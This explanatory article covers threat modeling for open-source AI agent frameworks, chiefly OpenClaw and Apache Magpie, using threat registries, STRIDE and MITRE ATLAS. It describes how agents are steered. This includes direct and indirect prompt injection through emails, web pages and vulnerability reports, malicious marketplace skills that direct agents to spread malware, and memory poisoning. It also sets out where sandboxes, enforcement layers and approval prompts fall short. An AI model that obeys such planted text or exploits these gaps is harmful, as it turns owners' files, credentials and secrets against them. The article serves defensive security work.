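# Community threat modeling for open-source agent frameworks

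## What a threat registry for an agent framework contains

Some open-source agent frameworks now use community threat modeling, in which anyone can contribute to a public record of what can go wrong with the software. An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, files, messaging channels and memory so that the model can do things like answer an email, edit a document or run a command. A threat model describes a system, what can go wrong with it, what its developers do about those problems, and how well those measures work. Its main part is usually a threat registry, a numbered list of threats to one project's own software, with ratings and mitigations.

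### OpenClaw in outline

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that people run on their own computers. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates its first release to November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. Its developers renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where developers star projects that interest them.

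The same paper divides the framework into seven parts, and a single message passes through most of them. When the owner writes to the agent on Telegram, a channel adapter, the code that links OpenClaw to Telegram, checks that the sender is on a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway. The gateway, which authenticates every connection and routes traffic between the other parts, sends the message to the agent runtime. The runtime assembles a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation, stored memory and the instructions of any installed skills. A skill is an extension that adds abilities to an agent, and it often consists mainly of written instructions. The runtime then sends the prompt to a model provider, such as the company behind Claude or GPT, or to a model on the owner's machine.

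The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something. The runtime itself handles simple requests, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and sends others through the gateway to a local execution process on the owner's computer. That process runs commands either inside a container, which is an isolated environment with limited access, or directly on the host with full access to its files.

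### Why text becomes a means of attack

In an agent framework, the model's output controls what the software does next, and anything in the prompt can influence that output. An attacker therefore doesn't have to find a flaw in the code, as they would with an ordinary program, where the code determines the behaviour.

Suppose an owner asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. In one message, a stranger asks the agent to forward the owner's invoices to an outside address. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is an instruction and which is material to summarise. If the model follows the stranger's request, the mail tool still works as its developers intended, with no crash or break-in.

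Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It is direct if the attacker sends it to the agent and indirect if the agent fetches content that contains it. Blocking messages from strangers stops only direct injection. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page of guidance for users, warns that web pages, attachments and pasted logs can carry instructions even when only the owner can message the bot.

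The guidance cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so these rates exclude harm done openly. A low success rate per attempt also offers less protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5% would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The guidance puts the success rate above 80% for attackers who study a defence and adapt to it.

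OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

### Six words, followed through one case

The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards consortium, defines a threat as a circumstance, event or action that could do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, and an attack exploits that weakness to carry out the threat. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, also counts accidents, such as a failed disk, as threats. This broader definition suits agents because a model can delete the wrong folder without an attacker.

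An incident is an attack or accident that has happened to real users, as opposed to a researcher's demonstration. A mitigation is a measure meant to make a threat less likely or less harmful. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for existing mitigations.

Malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for extensions, give a case for all six.

The *threat*, listed as T-PERSIST-001 in the project's registry, is that an attacker publishes a malicious skill. The entry would be valid even if nobody had ever tried to do this.

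The two *vulnerabilities* were that the marketplace did little vetting and that an installed skill had the agent's full powers. MITRE (2026), the US non-profit that keeps the ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI systems, observed that such a skill doesn't need to break the system because it can instruct the agent to do the damage.

The *attack* exploited both. Publishers uploaded skills that looked like ordinary tools for finance or productivity, with documentation that led people to download malware.

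The *incident* is called ClawHavoc. Oren Yomtov of the company Koi Security audited the marketplace when it held just over 2,800 skills and found that 341 of them, roughly one in eight, were malicious, according to CyberInsider's *341 OpenClaw skills distribute macOS malware via ClickFix instructions*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed, and that Trend Micro confirmed that some of them spread a program that steals data from Macs. SC Media reported a higher count, 1,184 skills, from the Chinese response team Antiy CERT. These figures are counts of uploaded skills, not infected computers, so the size of the harm remains unclear. In a separate event, which MITRE dates to 26 January 2026, researchers planted a poisoned skill and exploited flaws in the marketplace's interface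 to make it look trustworthy. The skill reached 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the event was a demonstration and so not an incident in this sense.

OpenClaw's registry, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, lists the *mitigations*. Publishers need a GitHub account at least 14 days old. A scanner searches each skill for known patterns of abuse, and a language model reviews it. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, also checks the skill if the marketplace operator has enabled it.

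Under *residual risk*, the maintainers acknowledge that sufficiently novel disguises can still pass the pattern scanner and that installed skills run with the agent's own privileges. They rate the threat Critical, but isolating skills is still only a recommendation. The listed controls therefore all address the first vulnerability, weak vetting, and by its own account the project has not fixed the second, the lack of isolation that let a bad download take control of the whole agent.

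### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who earlier led the design of a threat-modeling tool at Microsoft, introduced the four questions that most threat-modeling methods now follow. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) dates the work on their wording to 2006–2014. On The Threat Modeling Podcast, he recalled that he began with five questions and later dropped one about requirements and goals. He also stopped drawing them as a loop because it made the work look like an endless chore. Other people at Microsoft had written about threats to software since 1999, so Shostack contributed a common language more than the activity itself.

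OpenClaw's registry shows what the questions produce in practice.

- **What are we working on?** The registry opens with a table of the parts it covers, a diagram with five trust boundaries (points where data or control passes between parts trusted to different degrees) and a list of six data flows.
- **What can go wrong?** It lists 22 threats under eight headings taken from ATLAS, each heading an attacker's aim, such as execution or persistence. Three short chains show how single threats combine, for example a malicious skill that evades the scanner and then collects passwords.
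- **What are we going to do about it?** Every entry has fields for current mitigations, residual risk and recommendations. For indirect prompt injection, OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* lists markers wrapped around fetched content, a security notice and the resistance of the model itself. Its residual-risk field describes the wrapper as "soft guidance an adaptive attacker can erode."
- **Did we do a good job?** None of the registry's seven sections is about this. The maintainers do grade the marketplace controls, with "Medium" for the account-age rule and "High" for the size limit, but they give a short reason for each grade and no measurement.

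Many people replace the first question with "What are we building?", and OWASP uses both forms. Shostack objects that "building" leads a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. The objection matters less for a public registry, because its readers run the whole product. It still applies to a developer who is about to add one feature and wants to know which entries that feature affects.

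The fourth question is the hardest to answer, but the maintainers of Apache Magpie try to answer it. Magpie is a set of skills and tools that software project maintainers use to handle security reports, review contributions and prepare releases. Before publishing the current threat model, Magpie's maintainers backtested the draft by checking how it would have routed about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts (Apache Magpie, 2026). Three claims in the draft would have led them to dismiss problems that the project had fixed, so they narrowed those claims. The test covers only problems that people in the project already knew about.

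### Four documents that readers confuse

| Document | Question it answers | What one entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat registry | What can go wrong with this software? | A threat to one project, with its rating and mitigations |
| Shared catalog | How do attackers go after systems of this kind? | A technique or class of risk, for many systems |
| Advisory database | Which versions have a known flaw? | One vulnerability in specific versions of a program |
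| Vulnerability-report policy | Which reports will the project treat as vulnerabilities? | A rule about what is in or out of scope |

A single event can appear in several kinds of record. On 1 February 2026 a researcher showed that one click on a crafted link could give an attacker control of a computer running OpenClaw. The advisory, CVE-2026-25253, identifies the affected versions so owners can check whether to update. MITRE's catalog describes the same attack as a sequence of techniques, which stays useful after the flaw is fixed because another framework may have the same weakness.

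Prompt injection causes the worst confusion because a project's registry and its report policy can treat it differently. OpenClaw's registry puts direct prompt injection at the top of its risk matrix, rated Critical with top priority. But OpenClaw closes without action any report that shows only prompt injection and no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. These positions are compatible because attackers can steer every current model to some degree and no patch ends that, so another demonstration gives the maintainers nothing to fix. Still, people who read only the policy may conclude that the project sees no danger, and those who read only the registry may wait for a fix that nobody has promised. OpenClaw tries to prevent this by naming a separate file, SECURITY.md, as the authority on which reports count.

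Other projects combine these functions. Apache Magpie uses one document both to describe its threats and to assign each incoming report one of a fixed set of outcomes. The file's name is therefore a poor guide to which functions it serves.

### Who maintains them

According to OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model*, anyone can propose a threat by describing an attack in plain words, with no background in security. The maintainers promise a first look within 48 hours. They then check that the attack is feasible, assign it a number, match it to ATLAS and set its risk level. The maintainers know the software best, but they also have a reason to understate its risks, although they have rated three of the threats to it Critical. OpenClaw's security policy describes the project as "a labor of love," with no budget to pay for vulnerability reports.

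Foundations provide more structure. Magpie belongs to the Apache Software Foundation. In November 2026, a member of Magpie's management committee answered the open questions in the project's threat model and checked each answer against the code. Volunteers publish OWASP's guidance, and OWASP accepts change requests from the public. MITRE pays staff to work on ATLAS and invites outsiders to submit case studies.

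Security companies supply many of the findings. Koi Security uncovered the malicious skills, and HiddenLayer showed how a web page could plant lasting instructions in an agent. Some people in the industry also write complete threat models of software they do not maintain. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) sorts threats to OpenClaw into seven layers, from the underlying model upward. Outsiders are not defending their own product, but companies that sell protection benefit from alarming numbers.

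### Do the lists match what happens?

A registry is useful to the extent that its entries describe real attacks and its mitigations provide real protection. The malicious-skill entry meets the first condition, since attackers did what it describes. It shows foresight only if it was written before the incident, though it is still good record-keeping if it was written afterward.

OpenClaw's documents are inconsistent about what protection applies when the agent runs commands. The registry's diagram shows commands running in a container by default, with the host as an alternative guarded by approval prompts. In its guidance on prompt injection, however, OpenClaw describes the sandbox as opt-in, and in its trust model it states that commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, a deliberate choice for the user's convenience. An owner who read only the registry would have false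 assurance, because they would count on a barrier that the default installation lacks.

Anyone can look for more such gaps, because the record of failures is also public. Suwansathit and colleagues gathered 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw in under three months. For each one, a reader can check whether the registry had an entry for the threat and whether the mitigation in that entry would have helped.

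## Drawing the system and finding threats with STRIDE

A registry covers only the parts of a system that its authors thought about, so threat modeling starts with a drawing. Most teams draw a data-flow diagram and then go through it with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat.

### How to draw a data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. An external entity is a person or system that the developers don't control, such as the agent's owner or a website. A process is running code that acts on data, such as OpenClaw's gateway. A data store keeps data for later, such as a memory file or a folder of passwords. A data flow is an arrow that shows data moving from one of these elements to another. The analyst marks a trust boundary across every flow whose ends deserve different degrees of trust.

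*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes the order of work. Analysts begin with a context diagram, which shows the whole system as one box surrounded by its users and third parties. They then split the box into its main parts to get a level 1 diagram, and usually they can stop there. As they work, they write down their assumptions, such as that an attacker can listen in on the network, because they later use these to decide which threats apply.

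The context diagram for OpenClaw shows a single box surrounded by the owner, other senders, the model provider, websites and the ClawHub marketplace. The level 1 diagram splits the box into channel adapters, gateway, agent runtime and execution process, and adds the data stores they use, such as conversation history, memory and installed skills. Each exchange needs an arrow in each direction. When the agent requests a web page, the reply brings text written by a stranger to the process that decides which tools to call. This is the path of indirect prompt injection, and a diagram that shows only the request omits it.

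### OpenClaw's five boundaries and six flows

OpenClaw's maintainers draw five boundaries in a vertical stack, below an untrusted zone that holds the messaging apps.

1. Channel access: the gateway checks senders against an allowlist and authenticates connections. Pairing requests expire after an hour for chat contacts and after five minutes for other machines.
2. Session isolation: each conversation has its own key, built from the agent, the channel and the other person. Each agent has its own tool policy.
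3. Tool execution: commands run in a container or on the host, and a filter stops web requests to internal network addresses.
4. External content: the software wraps fetched pages, emails and automated notifications in markers and adds a security notice.
5. Supply chain: ClawHub vets skills before users install them.

A table of data flows accompanies the drawing.

| Flow | From | To | Data | Listed protection |
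|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Channel | Gateway | User messages | Encryption in transit, allowlist |
| F2 | Gateway | Agent | Routed messages | Session isolation |
| F3 | Agent | Tools | Tool calls | Policy enforcement |
| F4 | Agent | External sites | Web requests | Block on internal addresses |
| F5 | ClawHub | Agent | Skill code | Moderation, scanning |
| F6 | Agent | Channel | Responses | Output filtering |

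The table omits several data flows. F4 covers the outgoing web request, but no row covers the page that comes back, although boundary 4 is meant for that content and one of the registry's attack chains begins with a poisoned page. No row covers tool results or traffic with the model provider, which receives the whole prompt. The table also has no data stores, so an analyst working row by row would miss the agent's memory, where HiddenLayer showed that a web page can plant lasting instructions.

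Boundary 2 is weaker than its name in the diagram suggests. OpenClaw's trust model lists "Session key is a user auth boundary" as a common misreading, because the key only routes messages to the right conversation. OpenClaw tells anyone hosting several organisations to run a separate gateway for each. Session isolation therefore only separates the conversations of people who already trust one another.

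OpenClaw's developers also defend a boundary that they haven't drawn. A May advisory in OSV (2026), a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes agents changing the gateway's own configuration. The fix lets agents change only a narrow set of settings. Only the owner can reach the entry point, but the developers still rated the flaw high because "the model/agent is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) draws a line close to this boundary. It has only two boundaries, one between outside data and the components that reason about it, and one between reasoning and execution.

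The code is less tidy than either drawing. Suwansathit and colleagues found authentication and trust decisions scattered across every layer of a system that connects to more than fifteen external surfaces. A line on the diagram may therefore correspond to checks in several places, and an attacker can get through if any one of them is missing.

### Apache Magpie's boundaries, roles and adversaries

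Apache Magpie has no server. Its skills run on a maintainer's workstation inside a harness, an agent runtime such as Claude Code. Much of its work involves reports of unpublished vulnerabilities, so several of the nine boundaries it defines depend more on how secret the information is than on how the software is laid out.

| Boundary | Between | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Outside text and the model running a skill | Text that works as an instruction |
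| B2 | A skill and the private tracker of security reports | Unauthorised reading or changes |
| B3 | The private tracker and the public repository | A leak of confidential content |
| B4 | The time before and after disclosure | Publishing a flaw too early |
| B5 | The agent's machine and outside services | Stolen data going out, false data coming in |
| B6 | The model and the enforcement layer | Commands or files from a manipulated model |
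| B7 | The source of the code and the operator's machine | Hostile code in an install or update |
| B8 | Configuration and the agent | Settings that weaken safety rules |
| B9 | Magpie and other model providers | Confidential text reaching the wrong model |

B4 separates the time before the advisory, when information about a flaw is secret, from the time after it, when that information is public. A data-flow diagram has no symbol for a boundary in time, so the maintainers describe B4 in words.

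They also assign each of eight roles a degree of trust, with a reason. They trust operators because operators own the machine and approve every change, and project configuration because it enters only through a reviewed change. An operator's personal settings are trusted only by that operator. They trust upstream Magpie releases after verification, and a third-party skill source only at the exact version the project has pinned. They trust model providers only with the class of data the project has approved for them. They don't trust people who write emails, comments or code contributions, even when those people write in the private tracker. The eighth role is the model itself.

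The list of adversaries began in May 2026 with five:

- a malicious reporter, who writes to the security mailing list to manipulate the agent
- a hostile contributor, who searches public changes for clues to an unpublished flaw
- a compromised dependency, which runs code on the operator's machine
- a network attacker
- a negligent insider, who means no harm but pastes a secret into the wrong place or loosens the sandbox

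An October revision added profiles for a steered agent, a hostile repository that the operator opens but has not adopted, and a compromised distribution source. The profiles state what each attacker can and cannot do. The malicious reporter, for example, can write any email but cannot read the tracker. Contributors can use these limits to check whether a proposed threat needs a power that its supposed attacker lacks.

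### The model as a semi-trusted executor

Magpie's maintainers call the model a "semi-trusted executor" because it follows instructions but can make mistakes, and outside content can steer it. Suppose a vulnerability report contains hidden text that asks the agent to publish the contents of the tracker. The model may comply and propose a command. At B6, that command reaches the enforcement layer, a set of checks that run outside the agent's sandbox. These checks treat the command as untrusted input, whether the model was attacked or confused. If the command would change something, it also waits for the operator's approval.

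The steered agent can therefore write any command text and any file that the sandbox leaves open to it, but it can act outside the sandbox only through the enforcement layer or an approval. With this profile, the defence doesn't depend on the model resisting prompt injection, and the threat model covers honest mistakes without a separate category for them.

The "semi" is the weak point, because some of Magpie's rules depend on the model alone to carry them out. At B8, for instance, local settings may add to the safety rules but not weaken them, yet the model interprets those settings and no code checks the result. Only a writing convention keeps one skill from taking on the behaviour of another. On these points the maintainers are relying on the steered agent to enforce the rules on itself, and listing it as an adversary adds no protection.

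Human approval is also limited by the reviewer. The maintainers assume the reviewer is competent, and concede that if the reviewer approves everything, supervised drafting becomes the autonomous mode they chose not to ship.

### Setting the scope

A project sets the scope of its threat model by deciding which components to cover, whom to trust and which attackers to exclude. OpenClaw's model covers the runtime, gateway, channels, marketplace and MCP servers (outside programs that supply tools to the agent), and partly covers user devices. The project trusts authenticated operators and excludes hostile users who share one gateway. Magpie excludes malicious operators, attackers who already run code under the operator's account, malicious harnesses or model providers, and anyone who can break web encryption. It also leaves defects in the harness's sandbox to the vendor, although many of Magpie's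 protections depend on that sandbox.

This last kind of exclusion divides responsibility but doesn't remove the risk. If the sandbox fails, the operator loses the same files whether or not the failure is Magpie's responsibility. The reader has to find out who is responsible for that risk.

The cost of a wrong exclusion is clearest in Magpie's backtest. A person handling a report goes through the exclusions before the promised protections and stops at the first match, so an exclusion that is too broad closes a valid report before anyone compares it with a promise. The draft contained three of these:

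- It listed the framework's development tools as unsupported, which would have closed a report that a test runner followed file links out of the sandbox.
- It disclaimed certain advisory rules on shell commands in words that also covered file-editing bans the harness does enforce.
- It disclaimed limits on individual callers in words that also covered a report that the agent could edit the policy governing its own permitted operations.

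A later review found two more exclusions that were too broad.

Attackers also have reason to target a threat model's exclusions. Magpie's list of threats includes a reporter who plants text in a discussion so that the project will declare a whole class of findings harmless. A cautious project therefore keeps an adversary in scope until it can show why that adversary doesn't matter. Magpie kept the compromised distribution source in scope because the project's main branch currently requires automated checks but not a second person's approval.

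### The six categories and how to apply them

STRIDE is named for the initials of its categories. Each category is a violation of a property that a secure system should have, and applies only to certain kinds of element.

| Category | Property violated | What happens | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone passes as another user or program | External entities, processes |
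| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data or code without permission | Flows, stores, processes |
| Repudiation | Accountability | Someone can deny having done something | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone obtains information they should not have | Flows, stores, processes |
| Denial of service | Availability | Legitimate users lose access to a resource | Flows, stores, processes |
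| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Someone gains powers they should not have | Processes |

In STRIDE per element, the analyst looks up the STRIDE categories that apply to each element and asks whether a concrete threat exists in each category under the stated assumptions. An external entity needs two checks, a flow or a store needs three, and a process needs six. A small slice of OpenClaw with a sender, a message, the gateway and a stored transcript needs 2 + 3 + 6 + 3 = 14 checks. Spoofing at the gateway would mean that the gateway accepts a stranger as the owner. Tampering with the transcript would mean editing the history that the runtime later puts into a prompt.

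The work grows quickly because each check leads to a longer list of example threats. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, diagrams with an average of 14 elements had an average of 214 applicable threats. Microsoft's guidance lets analysts shorten the job by treating similar elements as one, which is called reduction. Reduction is risky for an agent framework. The owner's message and a fetched web page both reach the runtime as text, but they deserve very different levels of trust, and merging them would hide the threat of indirect prompt injection.

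In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst considers each arrow's origin, flow and destination together. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) quotes a warning from STRIDE's documentation that this version is "too complex to use without a reference chart handy." For example, when an external entity sends input to a process, the chart lists spoofing and repudiation as threats.

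STRIDE-per-interaction may be worth the extra work for agents because prompt injection depends on which source an input comes from. The analyst examines the runtime separately for each source that feeds it, including the owner, a web page, a skill and the memory, instead of only once, as in STRIDE-per-element.

### How Magpie used STRIDE for its security skills

Apache Magpie keeps its original STRIDE analysis as Appendix B of the current threat model. The maintainers grouped the security skills into six families rather than going element by element. The families follow the life of a vulnerability report: import, triage, allocation of a public identifier, public repair, closure, and the writing of security models. Each threat has a row listing its STRIDE category, adversary, boundary and mitigations.

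Of the 33 rows across the six families, twelve concern information disclosure, nine tampering, five repudiation, five elevation of privilege, one spoofing and one denial of service. That emphasis suits software whose main asset is secret information. But the maintainers don't explain why some families have no rows in certain categories. The closure family, for example, has only tampering and disclosure rows, and a reader can't tell whether the maintainers ruled out spoofing there or never considered it.

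The family of skills for writing security models shows why each new family needs its own STRIDE pass. The other families handle one report at a time as it moves toward publication. The security-model skills read the private history of many reports and produce a public document, so they can reveal a pattern across reports even if no single report leaks. An attacker who corrupts that document also affects every later decision that relies on it.

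Four further threats arise only when skills or circumstances combine. In the first, a reporter sends a message with a hidden instruction, and the import skill copies it into the private tracker. A week later, another skill reads the entry, which looks internal because the agent wrote it but still contains the instruction. Magpie's countermeasure is to treat the tracker as untrusted and filter it at every reading, but the maintainers concede under residual risk that they have only partly connected the filter to the individual skills.

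In the second combination, a tracker link and a public code change together confirm a secret flaw. In the third, a maintainer loosens the sandbox to find a bug and forgets to restore it. In the fourth, a compromised dependency sends a stolen credential to a site that the network rules allow.

The appendix can also block a release. A skill that drafts code changes and touches the security tracker needs a STRIDE row, and without one the project counts it as unreviewed. The contributor who proposes the skill must add the row in the same change, which keeps the analysis from falling behind the software.

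The rule can confirm that a row exists but not that it describes the right threat. The skill count is also inconsistent, since the appendix gives a total of fifteen but its family lists include only fourteen.

### Does STRIDE need a seventh category?

Microsoft designed STRIDE for ordinary software, and some researchers think it is not sufficient for agents. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an "A" for attacks specific to AI agents. This category covers four main threats: prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion.

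All four fit STRIDE's six original categories. Context poisoning is tampering with a store or flow that feeds the prompt, and reasoning subversion is tampering with a process. Unsafe tool invocation is elevation of privilege when the agent uses powers that the attacker lacks. Prompt injection can fall into any of several categories, depending on what the attacker achieves. Magpie's appendix has eight rows in which planted text steers the agent, and the maintainers filed four under tampering, three under elevation of privilege and one under information disclosure.

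The new category, "A", also differs from the original six because it names a means of attack, while they name effects on the system. Many threats would therefore belong under both "A" and one of the original six. If a row were marked only "A", the maintainers would not know whether they had to protect a secret, a file or a permission.

A reminder could still be useful, because analysts can miss a threat even when it fits a STRIDE category. The students in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment identified fewer elevation-of-privilege and repudiation threats than other kinds. Some of the worst results of prompt injection belong under elevation of privilege, so an analyst new to agents might well overlook them.

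ASTRIDE's evaluation doesn't show whether its seven threat categories work better than the original six, because Bandara and colleagues did not compare them. They trained image-reading models on about 1,200 artificial diagrams to list threats automatically, and they report training curves and example outputs. Before training, one model flagged only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterward it also flagged context poisoning and unsafe tool use, which is evidence that the training worked. However, the error on diagrams held back from training was up to three times the error on the training set, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

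*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories but reinterprets them. For example, spoofing includes impersonating a model, and repudiation includes losing the records that link an output to its source. Its case study ran 50 hostile prompts three times each against a chatbot, which tests the chatbot's defences, not an analyst's ability to find threats.

On present evidence, STRIDE doesn't need a seventh category. A project can get the same reminder by keeping the six and also asking, for every process that contains a model, whose text can reach it and whose powers it then acts with.

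### What experiments have found about STRIDE's yield

The controlled studies of STRIDE are dated, because the participants worked by hand, without language models, and none of them analysed an agent framework. The studies are still the best measurements of what people find with the method.

In the first study, from 2013, Scandariato and colleagues asked 57 master's students to analyse a digital publishing system. Ten teams in the first two years of the course worked on a version without security controls, and four teams in the third year worked on one with login and permission checks. Experts marked the results.

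In 2018, another experiment had 110 students analyze a home-monitoring system to compare STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction. Mbaka and Tuma repeated it in 2022 with 45 students, who mostly worked in pairs and had about half as much time.

| Study | Correct threats per hour | Reported threats that were wrong | Existing threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 1.8 | 19% | 64% |
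| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 0.5 | 24% | 69% |
| 2018 experiment, per element | 4.35 | 38% | – |
| 2018 experiment, per interaction | 3.27 | 42% | – |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 2.5 | 60% | Not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 3.57 | 57% | Not measured |

The hourly rates leave out the time the 2013 teams spent writing up their threats. Counting that time halves their rate from 1.8 to 0.9. The 2022 error rates are high partly because any threat without a description was marked wrong. One team had 63 threats marked wrong.

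Studies in 2018 and 2022 found no significant difference in speed or accuracy between STRIDE per element and STRIDE per interaction. Per element had the better averages in 2018 and per interaction in 2022. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two were equivalent but couldn't establish that they were. A project can reasonably choose whichever version suits its diagram.

The missed threats matter more for a registry. In the first two years of the 2013 study, teams found between 8 and 53 correct threats, and the hours they spent did not predict the number. The most successful team missed only two threats but also reported the most incorrect ones, 15. Teams that found the search harder tended to find more. The questionnaires suggested that students didn't realise how much they had overlooked. False assurance therefore starts with the people who write the list, because a long list of valid threats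 feels complete to them.

Professionals made fewer errors in the industrial case study *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019). One team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that adds risk information to the diagram and focuses on the most valuable parts. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. None was wrong, but 15 of the STRIDE team's threats lacked the detail needed to judge them, so that team had 12 usable threats to the eSTRIDE team's 13.

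*Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports two industrial case studies in which STRIDE and eSTRIDE users found the same number of threats in a given time, but eSTRIDE users found twice as many high-priority ones. That is a reason for volunteers with a few free hours to start with credentials and private data and go through the full diagram later.

It is less certain whether the diagram itself helps people judge a proposed threat. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) describes an experiment to test this, with and without advice from a language model, and a pilot with 41 students.

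Software can now produce the lists of threats. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that reads a project's source code and generates an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored its threats, attack trees and mitigations between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. These scores rate quality, so they can't be compared with the students' rates of missed threats. They do suggest that writing candidate threats is no longer the slow part, although someone still has to decide which ones are real.

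All of these results depend on who decides what counts as an existing threat. In the 2013 study, experts selected the threats that applied from Microsoft's published examples, so a threat counted as missed only if Microsoft had described it. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) instead uses the known flaws in applications that developers made vulnerable on purpose. This standard doesn't depend on the checklist the analysts used, but it still leaves out flaws that nobody knew about.

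## Describing attacks with MITRE ATLAS

STRIDE sorts threats by their effects on a system, not by how an attacker causes them. A team that finds "tampering with memory" in its own diagram can't use that label to look up who has done the same to other software. MITRE ATLAS is meant for such lookups. OpenClaw's maintainers took their registry's headings from ATLAS and matched each of their threats to an ATLAS entry.

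### How the catalog is built

MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems, according to project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Both catalogs organize attacks into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as keeping access after getting in, which is called persistence. A technique is a way to achieve that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique.

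Under persistence, for example, ATLAS lists AI Agent Context Poisoning, a technique in which an attacker manipulates the text that an agent's model works from. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, defines the technique's two sub-techniques by how long the effect lasts. Memory poisoning carries over into future chat sessions, while Thread poisoning lasts for the rest of one conversation.

Every item in ATLAS has an identifier. Tactics have an extra "A" in theirs, so the tactic persistence is AML.TA0006, while the technique prompt injection is AML.T0051. Indirect prompt injection, a sub-technique, is AML.T0051.001.

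A case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. MITRE links each mitigation to the techniques it should counter. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) writes these links as a relation R ⊆ T × M, a set of pairs in which T is the set of techniques and M the set of mitigations. One technique can have several mitigations, and one mitigation can serve several techniques. A reader can look up every mitigation paired with a technique, but will get the wrong ones if they misidentify the technique.

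The same paper points out that ATLAS mitigations are not tied to any particular technology, so a project has to specify what each one means before anyone can check it. "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data" could mean that OpenClaw disables its command tool whenever the prompt contains a fetched page, or that it asks the owner before using the tool.

Since version 5.0.0, each technique also has a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

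- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which people attack a system with permission, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

The label reflects the strongest evidence found anywhere. One incident is enough for a "Realized" label, no matter how long ago it happened or what software it involved. The label is therefore a poor substitute for a likelihood rating, which must apply to a particular system.

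### Growth and contributors

Version 5.0.0 dates from autumn 2025. The newer counts below come from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, and date from August 2026.

| | Version 5.0.0 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 112 (66 + 46) | 170 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

EC-Council calls all 170 entries "techniques", but the figure almost certainly includes sub-techniques, because Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November 2025, and that number is unlikely to have doubled by the next summer. If so, the list of techniques grew by about half in less than a year and the number of case studies by almost three-quarters. Mitigations grew by about a third, so ATLAS is adding descriptions of attacks faster than descriptions of defences.

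Much of the material on agents came from Zenity, which worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques in autumn 2025, adapting them from its own open-source list, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026.

Other entries came through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs research projects with member companies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit one such project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They thank 16 companies, mostly banks and technology firms, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. None is a volunteer project like OpenClaw. Outsiders can still propose entries through the ATLAS website, using forms that the project improved.

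The same project moved ATLAS to monthly releases. MITRE had published 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months, with only three in 2024. The version numbers now follow the calendar. For example, *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of ways to classify prompt injection, cites release v2026.08. Faster releases help defenders learn of new attacks sooner, but a registry's references can become outdated within weeks, and volunteers are unlikely to recheck 22 entries every month.

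### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

MITRE published a four-page investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February 2026, six days after the last event it covers. In it, MITRE wrote up four attacks as case studies.

| Case study | Date | What researchers showed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | 25 January | Access to stored credentials and full control of the agent's container | Owners had left hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet |
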